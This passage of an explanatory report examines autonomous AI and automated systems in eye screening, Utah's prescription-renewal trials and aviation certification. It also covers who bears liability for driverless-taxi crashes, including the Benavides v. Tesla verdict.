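| Correctly referred | 169 | 44 |
| Missed | 25 | 6 |
| Wrongly referred | 75 | 88 |
| Correctly cleared | 731 | 862 |

In the first practice, 69 percent of the people referred have the disease. In the second, only a third do, although the software is equally accurate in both.

A specialist soon catches a wrong referral by examining the patient and finding mild disease or none. A missed case is hard to notice because the family doctor cannot read the photographs, the patient often has no symptoms yet, and a negative result means waiting a year for the next screening. The software may detect the disease then, when it has probably advanced, but it will look like a new case unless somebody checks the old photographs.

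About 40 of every 1,000 people photographed would get no result because their pictures would be too poor to assess. In the trial, 10 of the 33 people without a result had the disease. A clinic that sends such people home without a referral will miss cases in addition to those the AI misses.

### Results since release

According to *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*, the maker reports that more than 1,000 clinics have used the system. The clearest benefit of autonomous screening so far is that more people get tested. *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints*, which proposes its own method for detecting retinal damage, cites a randomised trial in which an autonomous system raised the screening completion rate among young people with diabetes to 100 percent.

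Testing more people can make up for a good deal of inaccuracy. Suppose only half of the 194 people with the disease in the first practice would have gone to a specialist. A perfect specialist would find 97 cases, while the software, used on everyone, would find 169.

Its accuracy in ordinary clinics is harder to establish. A rival system, EyeArt, caught 95.7 percent of the cases that needed referral in 30,405 screening episodes in England's national programme. Human graders also read those photographs, but a clinic without graders has no second reading to compare with the system's. *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* points out that taking the clinician out of the process sacrifices "any continual feedback signal".

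Changes to IDx-DR's software get more outside scrutiny than changes to a robotaxi's, since Waymo's own board decides whether a new release is ready. The FDA's summary for a later version of IDx-DR, reproduced in Innolitics' *IDx-DR v2.3*, reports a comparison that found it equivalent to the earlier version. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* describes a new trial that the maker ran at eight practices in 2023 for a version with a handheld camera that sees less of the retina.

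### What the maker promises

*Artificial intelligence in retinal care* reports that the maker of LumineticsCore accepts liability by contract in place of the clinician, and calls the arrangement exceptional. It suits both sides, because family doctors would have good reason not to buy the system if they were liable for diagnoses based on photographs they cannot read.

A maker's promise about its software's output would cover a wrong result for an eligible patient with adequate photographs. The clinic still has to choose the right patients, send the referrals and call people back after a year. If the clinic tests someone who reports blurred vision and relies on a negative result, the mistake is the clinic's. The maker's contract with the clinic doesn't settle whether a patient can sue the maker directly, which depends on product liability law.

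The promise probably costs the maker less than it appears to. A patient who lost her sight would have to obtain the old photographs and find an expert to show that they already contained signs of the disease, and few people would know to do this.

### Prescription renewals in Utah

In January 2026 Utah announced a trial of software that renews prescriptions. The software company, Doctronic, charges $4 per renewal, according to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*. The patient proves her identity and photographs the pill bottle. The software checks a national pharmacy database and asks about side effects, allergies, other drugs and changes in health. It then renews the prescription or passes the case to a doctor.

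The 192 drugs on the original list include statins, antidepressants, contraceptives and asthma inhalers, but also blood thinners. The software may not handle controlled drugs, start a treatment or change a dose. The *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, 2026) reduces human review in three stages.

| Stage | Patients | When a doctor reviews the renewal |
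|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Before it goes to the pharmacy |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Afterwards |
| Three | Everyone after that | Afterwards, for 5 to 10 percent of renewals |

In October 2026 a doctor still had to approve every prescription renewal, according to the Hungarian news report *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (Origo, 2026). Patients would begin to depend wholly on the AI at stage two, when they could take the drug before a doctor had reviewed the case.

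Utah waived the state rules that prevented Doctronic's software from renewing prescriptions, and the FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene, according to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). Doctronic's executives regard the software as part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate. In KSL's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, they would not say whether they had sought the FDA's permission. The software may renew blood thinners without having gone through a federal review based on a trial, although software that can only recommend an eye examination did go through one.

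### What the early results can show

In the first five months, Doctronic's software recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91 percent of those recommendations, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. When the first doctor wanted more information, a second looked at the case. At least one of the two approved the renewal 97 percent of the time. Reviewers thought the software was too cautious in 31 percent of the cases it passed to a doctor.

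These figures measure agreement, which is weaker evidence than the eye trial's comparison with an independent standard. The sample was small, and the reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors. They judged each case from the information the software had gathered, so if the software failed to ask about a recent fall, the reviewers would not know about it. Utah's AI office has started an independent review.

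Out of 1,000 requests, the software would recommend about 720 renewals. If the 97 percent figure holds, about 22 of those would satisfy neither doctor. The 5 to 10 percent sample reviewed in stage three would include one or two of those 22, and the review would come after the patients had received their drugs.

About three months into the trial, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Outside testers had found weaknesses that a hostile user could exploit. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

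### The doctors' objections

On 20 April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the trial. Its members had learned of the trial only after it launched. They argued that each renewal is a chance to adjust a dose, spot an interaction or stop a drug that no longer helps, and that patients who miss that chance can stay on the wrong treatment for years.

The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) states that a doctor was reviewing every renewal. That answers the objection for stage one but not for the later stages, which are the purpose of the trial.

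The office's May *Policy Memorandum* (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, 2026) takes the medical objection more seriously. The pharmacy database shows which drugs a patient collected, but not whether her kidneys have worsened since, which a doctor could see from her blood tests. The office conceded that such gaps matter most in long-term illness, which is what Doctronic treats. But it recommended only that the company encourage patients to share their records, because requiring them to do so would shut out many people without a regular doctor, who make up about 22 percent of Utah's adults by one estimate.

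Its best argument is that ordinary renewals are often no more careful. Doctors covering for colleagues approve requests from a queue with little review, and Utah's pharmacists may already give an emergency refill without asking a doctor. Missed medication is also dangerous, and the office cites an estimate linking it to 125,000 American deaths a year. As with drivers, the answer depends partly on whether the software must match the average professional or a careful one.

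The office's defense of the drug list was less convincing. It said the list excluded drugs that need routine blood tests, but then proposed requiring recent test results before the software renews certain blood thinners and a diuretic. It also wanted to remove flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug. The state has since dropped two drugs from the list, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026).

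John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association, the largest American doctors' organisation, opposes AI that practises medicine on its own. He told the Los Angeles Times that such systems would have to meet the same high standards as people, and that he doubted they could. *Utah's AI Prescription Experiment Faces Resistance From the Medical Establishment* (Reason, 2026) reports that he also worried prescription renewals would lead to AI ordering diagnostic tests. His demand for high standards is sound, even though the association's members have an interest in keeping this work.

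Alan Smith, who chairs the licensing board, asked who would be liable for a harmful renewal. Doctronic's position was nearly the opposite of that taken by the maker of LumineticsCore. In its terms of service, Doctronic said it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The office proposed deleting the denial of liability and lifting the cap for renewals in the trial. Utah's agreement with the company preserves patients' right to sue. That right matters more because the state agreed not to enforce its rules on unprofessional conduct against Doctronic if the company kept to the agreement.

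Utah went further in October 2026, when a company called Nolla Health began offering prescriptions for eight acne creams and gels. Software chooses the treatment based on a scan of the patient's face. Doctors review the prescriptions for the first 100 patients in advance and those for the next 400 afterwards. This time the company met the licensing board first, and a doctor chosen by the board oversees the reviews. Each prescription carries the name of a clinician who didn't write it, which could make that person a moral crumple zone if a treatment goes wrong.

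### Finding the errors afterwards

Accuracy is much easier to measure before release in eye screening than in driving. About one in five of the trial's ordinary patients had the disease, and the Wisconsin readers could identify them, so a few hundred people were enough to test the system. Deadly crashes are so rare that a similar test of a driverless car would take hundreds of millions of miles.

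After release, failures are easier to notice in driving than in medicine. When Waymo's cars entered closed lanes, passengers and police saw it happen. No one sees software miss an eye disease, and a harmful prescription renewal may not look like an error. If a patient bleeds badly after Doctronic's software renews her blood thinner, the hospital that treats her may not know that software was involved, and some patients bleed when a doctor renews the drug too. Doctronic must report any harm from a renewal if it "becomes aware" of it, but it may never hear of this case.

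Small trials cannot settle the matter either. If renewals seriously harmed one patient in 1,000, there would still be a 37 percent chance that none of the 1,000 patients in stage two suffered such harm.

Someone therefore has to look for the errors. For eye screening, this would take fairly little work. In the first practice, one in 30 of the patients the software clears has the disease, so a specialist who reread the photographs of 300 cleared patients could find up to ten missed cases. The specialist would probably find fewer, because some of the damage in the trial may have been visible only in the wider photographs. To check renewals, the state could compare hospital admissions among Doctronic's patients with those among similar patients whose doctors renewed the same drugs. This would require hospital records that Doctronic does not control and far more than 1,250 patients.

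## Aircraft that must land or recover without the pilot

An aircraft in flight cannot stop and wait for help if the pilot collapses or a computer fails, so something on board has to keep flying it until it reaches a runway. Aviation authorities therefore set limits on how often equipment may fail. Before a design carries passengers, its manufacturer has to make the case that it meets those limits.

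### Targets too strict to test

The more harm a failure could do, the less often it is allowed to happen. The usual limits for airliners are averages over all the hours that a type of aircraft flies.

| Effect of the failure | Maximum rate per flight hour | Software level |
|---|---|---|
| Major: much more work for the crew, or discomfort and perhaps injuries | 1 in 100,000 | C |
| Hazardous: a few people seriously hurt or killed | 1 in 10 million | B |
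| Catastrophic: usually many deaths and the loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion | A |

*AC 25.1309-1*, an encyclopedia article on guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), defines "extremely improbable" as the last figure. The FAA's *14 C.F.R. § 25.4* (2024) defines it in words, as a failure that nobody expects to happen in the total operational life of all aircraft of one type. The two definitions agree fairly well, since at that figure a thousand airliners that each fly 60,000 hours would have 0.06 such failures on average.

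The one-in-a-billion figure comes from old accident records. Airliners once had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and failed systems caused roughly a tenth of them. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse, so system failures could cause at most one accident per 10 million flight hours. They assumed that an aircraft might have 100 failures that could destroy it, and allowed each a hundredth of that rate, or one per billion flight hours.

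Testing a target of one failure per billion hours would take 3 billion hours without a failure, by the rule of three (3 ÷ 10⁻⁹). A thousand aircraft each flying ten hours a day would need about 820 years.

Engineers rely on redundancy and analysis instead. Suppose a flight computer fails once in 100,000 hours. If a second computer can do the same job and fails independently, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours, which is within the limit. But if one failure in 1,000 has a cause that disables both, such as the loss of a shared power supply, the aircraft loses both computers about once in 100 million hours, which is ten times the allowed rate. This is why the FAA's *AC 25.1309-1B* counts any set of failures as a single failure unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent. For airliners, no single failure may be catastrophic, however rare it is.

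A backup may also have failed already without anyone noticing. If mechanics test the second computer only every 1,000 hours, the chance that it is broken averages 0.5 percent. The aircraft would then lose both computers at 50 times the permitted rate. In *System Safety Assessments* (2024), the FAA acknowledged that its rules had not prevented it from certifying an aircraft in which a hidden failure and one other could cause a catastrophe. The new rule limits the likelihood of such pairs.

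### How DO-178C treats software

Redundancy works poorly against software errors, because two computers running the same program contain the same errors. Engineers also have no good way to estimate how often per hour an undiscovered error will cause a failure. Aviation authorities instead ask for more rigorous development where an error could do more harm. Their main document for this is DO-178C. *Autonomous Advanced Aerial Mobility* (2023) describes it as covering everything from planning and requirements to coding, testing and verification.

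Suppose, as an invented example, that a warning must sound if the aircraft is below 500 feet with its landing gear up. Engineers break this requirement into more detailed ones, write code for each and test it. They also trace the code back to the requirements, and must justify or remove any line that no requirement explains. For level A software, the tests must show that each condition can change the outcome by itself. Here that takes three tests. The warning should sound when the aircraft is low with the gear up, but not when it is high with the gear up or low with the gear down.

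This process gives good evidence that the software does what its requirements state. It gives much less evidence that the requirements are right.

### Garmin's Autoland

Autoland, made by the American electronics company Garmin, lands certain light aircraft when the pilot can no longer fly them. It follows rules that engineers wrote and does not use machine learning. A typical emergency has six steps.

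1. A passenger presses a button. The system can also activate itself if the pilot stops responding, for instance from lack of oxygen, according to AOPA's *King Air autolands in Colorado* (2025).
2. Autoland takes over the flight controls and engine power. The cockpit screens tell the passengers what is happening.
3. It selects an airport by comparing distance, fuel, weather, terrain, wind and runway length.
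4. It transmits an emergency code, and a synthetic voice announces the aircraft's position and destination by radio. It cannot understand a controller's reply, so controllers have to move other aircraft out of its way.
5. It flies to the airport, descends, lines up with the runway using satellite navigation, and extends the flaps and landing gear.
6. It raises the nose just before touchdown, brakes along the centre of the runway and shuts down the engines.

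An automatic landing serves the same purpose as a driverless taxi's safe stop, but it is much harder to carry out. A car can reach its minimal risk condition in seconds, while an aircraft may need its engines, controls and navigation to keep working for many minutes.

Autoland handled its first real emergency on 20 December 2025. A King Air B200, a twin-engined turboprop built in 1984, was flying without passengers from Aspen, Colorado, when it rapidly lost cabin pressure at about 23,000 feet. King Air Magazine's *Garmin Autoland Achieves First Confirmed In-service Activation* reports that a workshop had installed the system that February. The two pilots put on oxygen masks. According to ABC News's *Small plane lands itself safely with Autoland system* (2025), the FAA said the pilot had lost communication with air traffic control and the emergency system had activated. The system selected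 Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport near Denver, and the aircraft landed there without injuries.

The automated radio calls reported "pilot incapacitation", according to Particle.news' *Garmin Autoland Executes First Real‑World Emergency Landing on King Air in Colorado*, and early news reports repeated it. The operator, Buffalo River Aviation, later said both pilots had been conscious and capable throughout, according to Aviation A2Z's *Garmin Autoland Lands Plane but Pilots Were Not Incapacitated* (2025), published while US authorities were still reviewing the event. Flying's *Garmin Autoland Passes First Real World Test* reports that, after some initial confusion, the pilots watched the system fly and chose not to disengage it because conditions were complex.

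Two professionals supervised the first emergency landing and could have taken over, so it did not depend wholly on Autoland. The landing shows that the whole sequence can work outside a test, but one success in one attempt is statistically compatible with a success rate as low as 5 percent. Nearly all the evidence that Autoland is reliable therefore has to come from the development and flight testing that preceded its approval.

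Falsely reporting incapacitation is less serious than missing it. A busy pilot can disengage the software, but if the software mistakes an unconscious pilot for a busy one, everyone aboard may die. It therefore makes sense to design such a system to err towards activating, provided that conscious pilots know how to stop it.

Autoland also replaces a worse alternative than a driverless taxi does. The taxi replaces a driver who would probably have completed the trip safely, whereas Autoland takes over when the pilot is unconscious and no one else aboard can fly. In that situation, a system that landed safely nine times in ten would save most of the people it carried. This argument covers only emergencies. Because the equipment is connected to the controls, it must also be extremely unlikely to interfere on the thousands of flights when nothing is wrong.

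### The Boeing 737 MAX

Autoland's designers planned for a pilot who does nothing. Boeing's designers planned for one who would correct the software within seconds.

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, which tended to push the nose up in some manoeuvres. Boeing added software called MCAS that countered this by moving the horizontal tail to push the nose down. In the original design, MCAS acted only when both the angle between the wing and the oncoming air and the force on the aircraft were high. Boeing later extended MCAS to lower speeds, dropped the force condition, and let each activation move the tail about four times as far.

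MCAS then depended on one angle sensor at a time, although the aircraft had two. On 29 October 2018 a badly calibrated sensor on Lion Air flight 610 read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS pushed the nose down, the captain brought it back up, and MCAS activated again. This happened more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing 189 people. On 10 March 2019 a false sensor reading set off MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, and the crash killed 157 people.

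Boeing had classed an unwanted activation in normal flight as major, not catastrophic, so the ban on catastrophic single failures did not rule out relying on a single sensor. In choosing this classification, Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and respond within about four seconds. A US House committee found in 2020 that one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator. The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered the other alarms that the same fault could set off, which would compete for the pilots' attention.

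A safety assessment that relies on the crew has to work for an ordinary crew on a bad day, and the one for this model did not. The Ethiopian crew cut power to the motor that moved the tail, but by then the aircraft was flying so fast that they could not turn the tail back by hand. Some people blamed the pilots, and they had a serious argument, because the Lion Air aircraft had the same fault on the flight before it crashed, and that crew, with help from a third pilot in the cockpit, cut the power and landed safely.

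The reviewers who might have caught the error lacked information. Boeing deceived the FAA about how widely MCAS could act and left the software out of the pilots' manual. The FAA had also delegated much of the certification work to Boeing employees authorised to act on its behalf. Delegation gives a regulator access to people who know the design, but they may hesitate to delay a project that their employer wants finished.

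Regulators grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, and the FAA cleared it to fly again in November 2020. The revised MCAS software compares both angle-of-attack sensors and stays off if they disagree. It activates only once for each high reading, and pilots can always overcome it by pulling back on the control column. Pilots must also do simulator training for an MCAS failure.

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information about such systems. The act also gives the FAA more control over the manufacturers' employees who act on its behalf, although the FAA still delegates work to them. The FAA's *AC 25.1309-1B* cites a section of the act in connection with clear documentation of failure modes and of how quickly pilots respond to them. This makes it harder for a manufacturer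 to leave an assumption like the four seconds unexamined.

### Where tracing stops working

MCAS was conventional software, so once investigators knew what to look for, they could find the rule that made it push the nose down. A neural network that locates runways in camera images has no comparable written rule for recognising a runway. Engineers can trace every line of the short program that runs the network to a requirement, but they can't do the same for the millions of numbers set during training, which determine whether it recognises a wet runway at dusk.

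*Framework for Certification of AI-Based Systems* (2023) therefore concludes that the DO-178 process "breaks down" for neural networks. *Certification of embedded systems based on Machine Learning* (2021) points out that without tracing, a developer cannot show that it has implemented the requirements completely or rule out unintended behaviour. The usual measures of test coverage also help little, because a single photograph can exercise nearly every line of the network's program. The developer could report almost full coverage from a test that revealed very little.

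Developers can test whether the training and test images cover all the conditions in which the network will operate, known as its operational design domain. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026) describes an approach suggested by the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which divides this domain into boxes and looks for empty ones. With ten conditions, such as haze, sun angle and runway width, and ten ranges for each, there are 10 billion boxes. A million images would fill at most 0.01 percent of them. Developers must therefore argue that many boxes are alike or that some combinations never occur.

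As in a car, conventional software can back up the network, for example by checking the runway the network reports against a map. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) cites a review that found no single method was enough at every level of criticality, because mathematical proof, monitoring during operation and design restrictions each meet only some of the objectives.

### Europe's proposed rules for AI

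EASA classifies AI by how much authority people give it. Level 0 covers AI that processes information with no link to decisions. The higher levels correspond roughly to supervision, standby and complete dependence on the AI.

| Level | What the AI does | What the person does | Latest EASA proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Helps someone understand a situation or choose an action | Decides and acts | Draft rules, November 2025 |
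| 2 | Can decide and act | Oversees it fully and can override it | Draft rules, November 2025 |
| 3A | Decides and acts with full authority | Monitors remotely | Draft guidance, June 2026 |
| 3B | Decides and acts with full authority | Nothing | Draft guidance, June 2026 |

None of these proposals is binding yet. Comments on the draft rules closed in March 2026, and EASA had not yet responded to them in September, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. A second proposal will adapt the general requirements to particular parts of aviation. The consultation on the draft guidance for level 3 ended on 12 August. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) reports that a joint standard for machine learning from the industry bodies EUROCAE and SAE International was still a draft on 2 October, with publication planned for 31 December.

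The proposals would replace much of the tracing with evidence about data and learning. In a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) says an applicant should be able to explain how it chose and labelled its data, whether the tests cover abnormal conditions, and how it will detect declining performance in service. The applicant must also show that the person's role is realistic, not just that a human is "in the loop", and this requirement would have exposed the weakness in the MCAS assessment.

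In its 2024 *guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, EASA said it would at first accept no learned components in items of the two highest assurance levels, where an error could contribute to a hazardous or catastrophic failure. Conventional software may therefore land an aircraft whose pilot is unconscious, but a neural network may not perform an equally critical function even with two alert pilots watching. This distinction makes sense if the quality of the evidence for the software's safety matters more than the presence of a person, as the MAX crashes suggest it should.

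The more permissive June draft would let an independent automated system monitor a level 3 system, according to the blog post *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026). People would then depend on two machines, and the developer would have to show that the two do not fail in the same conditions. The draft would also let an application with a proven net safety benefit meet an assurance level one step lower, except where failure could be catastrophic. This could suit emergency systems, where the alternative is having no pilot at all, but a developer could exaggerate the benefit to avoid stricter checks.

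### What roads can borrow from aviation

Aviation's safety targets per hour are closer to road safety than "one in a billion" makes them seem. The American death rate that Kalra and Paddock used equals about one death in 3 million hours of driving, at an average of 30 mph. The comparable aviation target is one catastrophe in 10 million hours for all systems together, though that catastrophe could kill hundreds of people.

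The larger difference between aircraft and cars is how much people control the surroundings. Professional crews train for failures in simulators, mechanics inspect aircraft on a schedule, and controllers can clear a runway for an aircraft flying itself, but nobody can clear a city street each time a driverless taxi's sensor fails. Redundant brakes and computers suit cars as well as aircraft, but the hardest part of driving is recognising what is on the road, and developers rely on learned components for that.

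Independent investigation would be easier to copy from aviation to robotaxis. The NTSB has to investigate civil aviation accidents in the United States, but it chooses which road crashes to examine. Aviation authorities also have to respond to its recommendations. For most robotaxi crashes, the public depends on what the company reports and what NHTSA decides to investigate.

Aviation's slow rulemaking is harder to recommend. The FAA's 2024 rule on hidden failures revised criteria from 1970, drew on working groups that began in the 1990s and responded to NTSB recommendations from 1999. EASA had adopted matching criteria in 2020. This pace is tolerable for airliners because their designs change slowly, so evidence from years of service still applies to the next flight. Waymo, by contrast, put its school-bus fix on every car in 12 days. A review lasting years would have left the fault in cars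 on the road, but a faster one would still have needed someone outside the company to check that the fix worked.

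## Who is liable when the machine was in control

When a fault gets past every check and hurts someone, a court has to decide who is liable. After an ordinary crash, it is usually a negligent driver. According to *Mind the Gaps* (2025), the injured person normally has to show that she suffered harm, that the driver owed her a duty of care, that he breached it, and that the breach caused the harm.

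Someone injured by a driverless taxi has no driver whose carelessness she could prove. The passenger had no duty to watch the road, and a remote agent may never have received a request for help. The software made the decision, but it isn't a legal person, so it can't owe a duty or pay damages for breaching one, whereas the company behind it can. Lawyers disagree about how far the law must change to hold the company responsible. Casey (2020), in *Robot Ipsa Loquitur*, disputes the common view that robots seriously challenge the existing rules on negligence and defective design. The title plays on *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"), a doctrine that lets a court infer carelessness from an accident that would not normally happen without it.

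### A taxi enters a closed lane

In a hypothetical case, an empty driverless taxi in an American city fails to recognise a sign closing a freeway ramp. It drives into the closed lane and hits a road worker setting out cones, breaking her pelvis. One company wrote the software, runs the taxis and holds the car's recordings. The worker's losses come to $400,000. What she must prove to recover them depends on which liability rule applies.

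| Rule | What she must prove | Where the evidence is | Cost of proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defective design | A reasonable alternative design would have prevented the injury | The company's software, training data and tests | High |
| Failure to warn | The company should have warned someone, and a warning would have prevented the injury | The company's records of known weaknesses | Fairly high |
| Operator negligence | The company ran the service carelessly | Incident reports and records of decisions | Moderate |
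| Strict liability | The taxi injured her | Police and medical records | Low |

American courts use two main tests for defective design. Under the first, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, but courts often avoid this test for complex products. Under the second, courts weigh the danger against the cost of a safer design. The worker's expert might say that the taxi should have received closure schedules from the road authority. The company could reply that the schedules are often wrong, and that a car that brakes for every doubtful closure will get hit from behind. To settle the argument, the expert would need to test the alternative, probably in the company's simulator.

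The company may well fix the fault a week after the crash. In federal court, the worker generally can't use that repair to prove the earlier software was defective. The rule exists so that companies don't delay repairs for fear of losing a lawsuit, but it deprives her of what looks like her best evidence.

A failure-to-warn claim fits this case poorly. A warning to passengers would not have helped, since the taxi was empty and the worker would never have seen it. She would have to argue that the company should have told road authorities about the weakness, and that the crew would then have put cones across the ramp. Her claim is much stronger if the company's safety case listed ramp signs as a limitation. A court might also fault the company if it never looked for such weaknesses.

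An operator can be negligent even if somebody else made the software. If another taxi had driven past a similar sign two weeks earlier and the company had kept its freeway service running, a jury could easily find the company careless. If this was the first such event, the company could point to its tests, audits and release committee as evidence of reasonable care. The worker might invoke *res ipsa loquitur*, but a court would have to decide whether such an accident normally implies careless management or only imperfect software.

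Full strict liability removes these arguments because the worker has to prove only that the taxi injured her. American lawyers also use "strict liability" for product claims in which the victim must still prove a defect, which causes confusion. German law already applies full strict liability to vehicle owners. *Reasonable, adequate and efficient allocation of liability costs for automated vehicles* (2018) describes how German law combines this with fault-based liability for the driver, and leaves the owner's insurer to pursue the manufacturer if the automated system was defective. The expensive dispute about software then takes place between the insurer and the manufacturer, which can both afford it.

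### Judging the software as a driver

William Widen, a law professor at the University of Miami, and Philip Koopman want to keep the ordinary negligence claim and extend it to computers that drive. *Winning the Imitation Game* (Widen and Koopman, 2023) proposes that legislatures create a legal category called the "computer driver". If a computer driver drove negligently, the victim could claim against its manufacturer. Their draft statute, in *Liability Rules for Automated Vehicle* (Widen and Koopman, 2024), requires the care expected of an attentive, unimpaired human driver in similar circumstances.

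The road worker would then need to show only that a careful driver would have seen the sign and stayed out. A photograph of the sign, the police report and a colleague's testimony might be enough. Breaking a traffic law is often negligence in itself. Like a human driver, the company could still argue that she shared the blame, for instance by stepping out of the marked work area.

The effect on cost could decide whether she has a case. Suppose her lawyer takes a third of any award, pays for the evidence, and gets that money back only if she wins. The costs and chances below are assumptions.

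| | Defective design | Careful-driver standard |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of experts and evidence | $250,000 | $20,000 |
| Chance of winning | 50% | 90% |
| What the worker keeps if she wins | $17,000 | $247,000 |
| Lawyer's average result | Loses $58,000 | Gains $118,000 |

On these figures, no lawyer working for a share of the award would take the design claim, even with a 50% chance of success. Koopman and Widen (2024) make the same point more generally in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, saying that in ordinary crashes, claims based on driving fault are cheaper to resolve than product claims. Koopman (2023), in *A Liability (Duty of Care) Approach for Automated Vehicles in Three Parts*, would keep product liability for its more usual role.

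A good overall safety record would not excuse the company. Koopman and Widen argue that courts don't forgive a driver who runs a red light just because he has driven well for 40 years, and that someone who saves 1,000 lives "does not get a coupon for one free homicide". Their argument is right for compensation, because the worker's injury costs the same however many crashes the fleet has avoided elsewhere.

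The main objection is that a human standard fits a machine imperfectly. Suppose the worker had been standing in the dark, where no careful driver could have seen her in time but the taxi's laser sensors could. The taxi drove no worse than a careful person, so she may get nothing, although the company could have prevented the injury. She could still bring a product claim, with all its costs. A weaker objection is that the company must pay even when its engineers took every reasonable precaution, which may seem an odd use of the word "negligence". It is weaker because a taxi firm already pays when a carefully chosen human driver makes a careless mistake.

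### Making manufacturers pay without fault

Abraham and Rabin (2019), in *Automated Vehicles and Manufacturer Responsibility for Accidents*, would assign liability without regard to fault. Their model is workers' compensation, under which employers pay for injuries at work whether or not they were careless. They expect disputes over alternative software designs to become so costly and indeterminate that courts should stop hearing them, especially once cars keep learning as they drive.

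*Driverless Vehicles and Manufacturer Responsibility for Accidents* (Bloomberg Law, 2018) summarises a scheme in which manufacturers of Level 4 and 5 vehicles would pay into a national fund. Their contributions would depend at first on market share and later on how often and how badly their vehicles hurt people. The fund would cover any bodily injury "arising out of the operation" of such a vehicle. A road worker injured by one would receive all her medical expenses, up to $1 million in lost wages, and up to $500,000 on a fixed scale if the injury was permanent. In return, she would normally give up the right to sue over a defect.

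Deciding which injuries the vehicle caused is difficult. In a review for the legal site Jotwell, Ellen Bublick points out that weather, road design and theft of metal from road equipment can contribute to a crash. If the crew had put the closure sign behind a tree, the taxi company would have to pay for the crew's mistake. A fund that tried to separate such cases would bring back the disputes it was meant to avoid. A fund that paid in all of them would be simpler, but it would weaken the link between what a manufacturer pays and how safe its cars are. Bublick also notes that the scheme could make a safer kind of car more expensive, which Abraham and Rabin suggest offsetting with subsidies.

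The scheme would also start late. Abraham and Rabin proposed introducing it when 25 percent of vehicles registered in the United States are highly automated, though they did not insist on the figure. That would be roughly 70 million vehicles, whereas Waymo's November 2026 recall covered 4,488. The careful-driver standard is the more useful reform for people whom driverless taxis injure in the next few years, because it works however many automated vehicles are on the road.

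### Benavides v. Tesla

The best-known American verdict on automated driving involved a driver who was supposed to be watching the road. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, using Autopilot, a Level 2 system. He dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026), and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside it. The crash killed her and severely injured him.

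Tesla argued that McGee was entirely to blame. It said he had also been pressing the accelerator, which overrode the car's speed control. The plaintiffs argued that Autopilot was defectively designed and that Tesla had given inadequate warnings. On 1 August 2025 the jury put 33 percent of the blame on Tesla, according to Bloomberg Law's *Tesla Must Pay $243 Million Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2025). Tesla's share of the compensation was about $43 million, which implies a total of about $130 million. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone.

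Evidence was hard to get in this case too. Value the Markets' *Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $240 million in Autopilot crash* reports that the plaintiffs hired a forensic expert who recovered data that Tesla had repeatedly denied having. Tesla said it had made an honest mistake. A victim with a smaller claim might not have been able to afford the expert.

The punitive award depended partly on Tesla's advertising. WSHB, a law firm that represents defendants, explains in *Benavides v. Tesla* that the judge let jurors consider the marketing of Autopilot together with testimony about its design and warnings. She ruled that they could conclude from this evidence that the company had consciously disregarded known risks. The firm thinks the marketing evidence inflamed the jury.

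Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. In support of Tesla, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) says the verdict would impose a duty to adopt safety features that are not standard in the industry. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that a company cannot deserve punitive damages when the jury held the driver primarily responsible.

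The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to overturn the verdict or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation, according to ifeng's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026). If the court applied that limit to Tesla's $43 million share of the compensation, the company's total bill would fall to about $172 million.

In September, the plaintiffs responded that the jury had enough evidence to find that Tesla misled McGee about Autopilot's safety and that defects contributed to the crash (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). In its latest known filing, Tesla again blamed the driver's recklessness and denied that any defect caused the crash (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*). The appeal was still pending when that article was published on 9 November.

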